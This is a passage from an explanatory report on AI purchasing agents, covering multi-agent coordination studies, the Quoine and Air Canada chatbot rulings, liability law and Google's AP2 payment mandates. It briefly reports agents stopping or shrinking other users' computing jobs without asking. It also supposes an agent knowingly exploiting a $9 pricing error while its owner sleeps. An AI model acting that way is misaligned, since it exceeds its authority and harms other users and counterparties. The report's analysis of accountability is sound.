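Agents can also perform poorly when their users have no conflict over price. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with a team of agents, one per person, that could exchange messages. The scores measure how much of the best possible result each arrangement achieved or, for the clinic, how many urgent patients got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

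| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the computing test, many agents in the larger teams never acted. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents also frequently stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking.

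The fourth setting is closest to shopping. Groups of 4 to 16 people ordered food with a shared spending cap, or booked a trip and divided the bill. One person had a particular request, such as paying more than an equal share so the others could pay less. A single agent honored the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The separate agents nearly always passed the request on, but the agent that paid often had not read it before paying. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked payment while messages were unread, and 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without the rule. Letting only one agent pay made almost no difference.

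Separate agents can work well with better instructions. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams reached 95% after Paliskara and colleagues told them to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending a call. The single agent reached 84% without those instructions.

A family or a company could use a single agent for its shared purchases, but a buyer and a seller can't share one, because the agent would have to decide which of them gets the better price. If all the sellers in a market used a single agent to set their prices, they would be a cartel.

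### The same weakness as house-buying algorithms

An agent that reveals a shopper's budget gives the seller an information advantage like the one homeowners had over instant buyers. If the agent discloses that the shopper can pay $1,200 for a $1,000 laptop, the seller has little reason to let its own agent offer a discount.

Zillow found out it had overpaid for houses when it resold them. A shopper whose AI agent overpays for a laptop doesn't resell it, so the overpayment never shows up as a loss. The laptop arrives, the agent has stayed within its budget, and the price seems fair, so the shopper has little reason to suspect a problem.

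A consumer group could send several agents to buy the same goods and publish the prices they got, much as volunteers did to expose Instacart's price tests.

### Why a weak agent may still be worth using

People often don't bargain because it takes time and can be unpleasant. Many of the things employees sold in Project Deal would probably have stayed in their closets otherwise. In Anthropic's survey of participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service. The participants had volunteered for the experiment and received $100 to spend, so the figure would probably be lower among the general public.

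Businesses use agents for a similar reason. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses them to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and such contracts are often too small to justify a person's time. In their experiments, agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the possible joint gains, before subtracting any losses from delay. In the Microsoft simulation, leading models also chose better restaurants than a customer who picked the cheapest one with the right dishes, because the models asked about amenities first.

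A price gap between agents moves money from one user to the other, so both can still be better off than without agents. Suppose haggling over a $20 item takes half an hour, and the buyer values that time at $7.50. A buyer who would have bargained as well as Opus loses $2.45 by using Haiku but saves time worth $7.50, for a net gain of $5.05. Project Deal can't show whether people gain this much, because it had no group of employees who traded for themselves.

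Whether it is worth letting an agent haggle depends on the size of the purchase. On the $26,995 Camry, a weak agent would cost the buyer about $840, which equals the value of 56 hours of haggling at the same $15 an hour. The buyer could still have the agent collect quotes from every nearby dealer, then personally spend an afternoon bargaining over the best one.

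## Who answers for a price that software set: Quoine, Air Canada and agent payments

A buyer whose agent overpays by $840 for a car may want the money back, and a dealer whose agent sells below cost may want the car back. Whether they can get it back depends mostly on old rules about contracts and mistakes, which courts have begun to apply to software.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

The most detailed ruling on a price that two programs agreed on is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making there, meaning it kept posting offers to buy and sell so that other traders had someone to trade with. A program set these offers using prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, so it could no longer read outside prices and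 stopped posting offers. Nobody noticed, because the alert for this kind of fault was off.

Over the next six days, traders used up most of the old offers to exchange two cryptocurrencies, ether and bitcoin. Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software valued their positions at the few odd prices left, calculated that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

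That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its program normally based its offers on the 20 best orders on the exchange and couldn't run without any, so B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written in a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,093 bitcoin. Bitcoin traded at roughly $1,200 at the time, so B2C2 gained about $3.7 million. The exchange's software didn't check whether the customers could pay, and one of them, Pulsar, spent around 3,000 bitcoin when it had only about 13.5.

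At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back, and B2C2 sued.

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. A risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court found that Quoine had not given users enough notice of the statement for it to be part of the contract. Quoine might have avoided the case if it had properly added a cancellation clause to the contract.

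### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defense was *unilateral mistake*. A court can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about something fundamental and the other side knew about the mistake. Singapore's courts had already applied this rule to human buyers. An online shop, Digilandmall, had listed S$3,854 printers at S$66, and six people ordered 1,606 of them. The shop didn't have to deliver, because the buyers had realized the price was an error.

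In Quoine's case, two programs made the trades around midnight with no person watching. Four of the five judges examined what the programmer knew, because B2C2's program was *deterministic*, meaning the same inputs always produced the same output. Under their test, a court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. The court considers everything he learned up to the moment of the trade, so a firm that discovers the other side's fault and lets its program keep trading can't rely on having been innocent when it wrote the code.

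Boonen passed this test. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in a freak market, he had reduced it twice, and he didn't know that Quoine's program had stopped. The majority also held that the two customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The trades therefore stood, and B2C2 was entitled to the proceeds.

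The majority reasoned that people who trade through programs accept trades they haven't seen, and that neither side had bargained for a chance to review them. Undoing trades can also hurt the other side. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had used nine other exchanges to sell almost a third of the bitcoin it had received.

Lord Mance, a former judge of the British Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen a fundamental error. B2C2 recognized such an error as soon as a person there looked at the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He thought a court could refuse to undo the trade if a third party had already bought the bitcoin in good faith.

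Lord Mance's test suits pricing errors better. The majority's test puts a programmer who never thinks about when a fallback price might apply in a stronger position than one who does, although the words "should have known" limit this advantage. But Lord Mance's test would leave traders unsure whether an unusual trade was final. An exchange can avoid both problems by publishing a cutoff in advance. For example, it could say that it will cancel any trade more than 60% away from the last normal price.

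### An agent whose price nobody wrote

The majority relied on the program being deterministic. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". A language model can give different answers to the same request, and nobody writes its prices in advance as Boonen did.

Suppose a shopping agent finds $900 laptops listed at $9. It notes in its log that the price must be a mistake and orders 50 while its owner is asleep. The table shows how this case and others might be decided.

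| Situation | Can the mistaken side cancel, under the majority's test? | Under Lord Mance's? |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer sets a fallback price for safety, and a fault triggers it | No | Yes |
| A programmer sets a price that only a mistaken buyer would accept, to profit from it | Probably | Yes |
| The owner notices the other side's fault and lets the program keep trading | Probably | Yes |
| An agent notices the mistake, but no person does | Unclear | Yes |
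| The market price really does rise 250-fold | No | No |

Read strictly, the majority's test would let the owner keep the laptops, since no human knew about the mistake. This would be a bad rule because owners could profit from other people's errors by not checking what their agents do. The problem grows as agents become more capable, because they can spot errors better, and as they become more autonomous, because they can complete more deals before any person finds out.

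A court could instead treat what the agent recorded as something its owner knew, much as it treats what an employee learns at work. But firms might then keep fewer records, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what drives its behavior. A court applying Lord Mance's test wouldn't need the agent's records, because the test depends on how a $9 laptop would look to a reasonable buyer.

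### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused to give it, even after admitting that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

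The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" phrase is Rivers's summary of the airline's position, though some later accounts quote it as the airline's own words.

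Rivers ruled that a chatbot is just part of the website, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, so it owed Moffatt the difference between the two fares, C$650.88. With interest and fees, the total was C$812.02. The award seems to be C$20 too low because of two addition errors. The ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and the discounted fares add up to C$969.48, not C$979.48.

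This ruling carries limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and Air Canada didn't submit the contract terms it relied on. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. That seems right, since Rivers would have reached the same result if an employee had typed the wrong policy onto a web page.

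The ruling also wouldn't help every customer who gets a favorable message from a chatbot. Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to believe the chatbot's answer. A customer who talks a shop's agent into selling a Cybertruck for $1 would have a hard time arguing that it was reasonable to believe the offer.

### One wrong price, followed through the chain

Air Canada was the only defendant, but several firms usually help produce an agent's price. Suppose a developer supplies a language model, a vendor builds a pricing agent on it, and an appliance shop uses the agent. A supplier charges the shop $400 for a coffee machine. The vendor's software drops a zero, so the agent receives a cost of $40. Its instructions are to add 25%, so it proposes $50 instead of $500. A shop employee approves the price along with 3,000 other changes.

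By noon, 150 people have bought one machine each. A reseller has ordered 50 more after messaging a friend that the price was obviously wrong. The shop loses $350 on each machine it delivers, or $70,000 on all 200.

The shop can probably refuse the reseller's order, as Digilandmall did with its printers, which would save it $17,500. The other buyers may have thought the price was a sale price. If the shop's terms don't let it cancel their orders, it loses $52,500 on them. If it then tries to recover that loss from the vendor, their contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, or $12,000.

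| Party | Part in the error | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its model calculated correctly from a wrong cost | $0 |
| Vendor | Dropped the zero | $12,000 |
| Shop | Let a price fall 90% without a separate check | $40,500 |
| Employee | Approved the price without looking | $0, but perhaps a warning |
| Reseller | Knew the price was wrong | $0, but loses the bargain |

The vendor caused the error but pays less than a quarter of the loss. Caps like this are common in software contracts, and a small shop can rarely negotiate a higher one. The shop would also struggle to sue the developer, because the two have no contract and courts in English-speaking countries are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. Careless statements like the chatbot's are one exception.

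Either the vendor or the shop could have prevented the loss by limiting how far a price could fall in a day. A price floor set at cost would not have worked, because the software had the wrong cost.

### Is nobody accountable?

When an AI makes a decision in a deal, someone is usually still accountable to the person on the other side. The Singapore Court of Appeal drew on English cases from long before language models. In 1971 Lord Denning treated the owner of an automatic parking-ticket machine as the one making the offer to the driver. In 2007 an English court held insurers to policies their software had issued, even if nobody at the insurer knew about them yet. Regulators also penalized Knight Capital and Citigroup for lacking controls, although nobody at either firm had meant to place the trades.

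*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on this subject, found no example of a defendant who had escaped liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. It cited Air Canada as a defendant that had tried.

The worry is more justified when nobody notices the harm. If the vendor's mistake had made the coffee machine $20 too expensive, 200 buyers would have lost $20 each and the shop would have gained $4,000. The buyers would have had no reason to suspect an error, and few people would go to a tribunal over $20. If rival agents reach high prices without communicating, the shoppers who pay them may have no claim, because antitrust law mostly targets agreements.

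Blame can also fall on the wrong person within a firm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The employee with 3,000 prices to approve is in that position. The shop can say that a human reviewed every price, but it gave the employee no realistic way to find the bad one. It would be fairer to hold responsible whoever could have added the limit on price changes, which the employee had no power to do.

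### The law in December 2026

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously (Civil Code section 1714.46). The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill because they feared it would block other evidence about the AI system. The final text lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In California, the appliance shop could therefore still blame the vendor for the missing zero, but not the agent for choosing $50. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Its immediate effect is probably small because the argument it rules out had not yet succeeded.

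American law has dealt with "electronic agents" since 1999, when the term meant fairly simple programs. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two such programs can form a contract even if no person knows about it. The act also lets a buyer cancel an order made by mistake, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the seller's website gave no chance to correct it. The buyer must report the mistake promptly and return the goods unused. A seller can usually prevent such cancellations by adding a confirmation page.

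That protection covers mistakes an individual makes when dealing with someone else's program, but it doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the individual's own AI agent. If the agent orders 100 instead of 10, the buyer may have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, and an American court would then face much the same question as the judges in Singapore. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognizes contracts that electronic agents make, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind, but it doesn't define when an action is attributable.

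The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and a person injured by software doesn't have to prove negligence. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The directive will do little for people who paid a wrong price. According to the European Parliament's summary, it covers only death or injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Under the directive's preamble, purely financial loss does not trigger liability by itself. Suppose a home agent buys electricity when it is cheap and turns the heating down when it is expensive. The owner may have a claim under the directive if the agent turns the heating off in January and the pipes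 burst, but not if it signs a contract that costs €500 a year too much. Bloomberg Law reported that the rules also don't help companies sue, so the appliance shop couldn't use them against its vendor. These losses remain a matter for contract and consumer law.

### Signed spending mandates

Payment companies need to know whether a customer authorized an agent's purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of what the user has allowed. The signature shows who approved the record and whether it was changed later. *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced that Google was transferring AP2 to the alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. It also announced a version that lets agents pay while the user is away.

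Suppose a user wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts a mandate with the conditions, such as the acceptable shoes, the permitted shops and the budget.
2. The user approves it on a screen that runs on ordinary software, with no language model involved.
3. When the price falls to $95, the shop sends the agent a signed cart.
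4. The agent signs a final mandate for that cart.
5. The shop's software checks the cart against the user's conditions, and the payment companies' software checks the payment. If either check fails, the purchase stops.

The budget is therefore a hard limit, enforced by software that the agent doesn't control. A short expiry time reduces the risk further, and a sample mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lasts one hour. But each budget covers only its own mandate, so a user with five open $1,000 mandates could spend $5,000. AP2 also forbids an agent to reuse a mandate unless the first purchase was rejected. A faulty agent might break this rule, so the payment company should enforce it too.

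Mandates would settle some disputes better than others.

| Dispute | What the signed records prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid $120 despite a $100 limit | The purchase broke the user's conditions | Which of the companies that should have stopped it pays |
| The agent paid $99 for shoes that cost $70 elsewhere | The purchase met the conditions | Whether the agent should have searched harder |
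| The agent misunderstood the request and put the wrong shoes in the mandate | The user approved those shoes | Whether the user or the agent's developer bears the cost |
| The shop listed $95 shoes at $9.50 by mistake | The shop offered that price | Whether it can cancel because of the mistake |

AP2 isn't designed to answer the questions in the last column. The AP2 overview lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the payment network and the payment processor as parties who might be accountable for a wrong purchase. AP2's stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks set their own liability rules, and dispute handling is outside the specification's scope.

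A mandate can also weaken the user's position. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, but a purchase that meets the conditions in a signed mandate will be hard to call unauthorized. Because the agent drafts those conditions, a misunderstanding can become part of the document later used as proof of what the user wanted. The approval screen is only a soft limit, so it may not catch the mistake.

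Conditions that software can check also capture only part of what people want. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the budget, but "close" has to be turned into something like a list of acceptable seats. To find out whether the agent paid more than it had to, the user would need a record of the other offers it saw, which the agent could save with the receipt.
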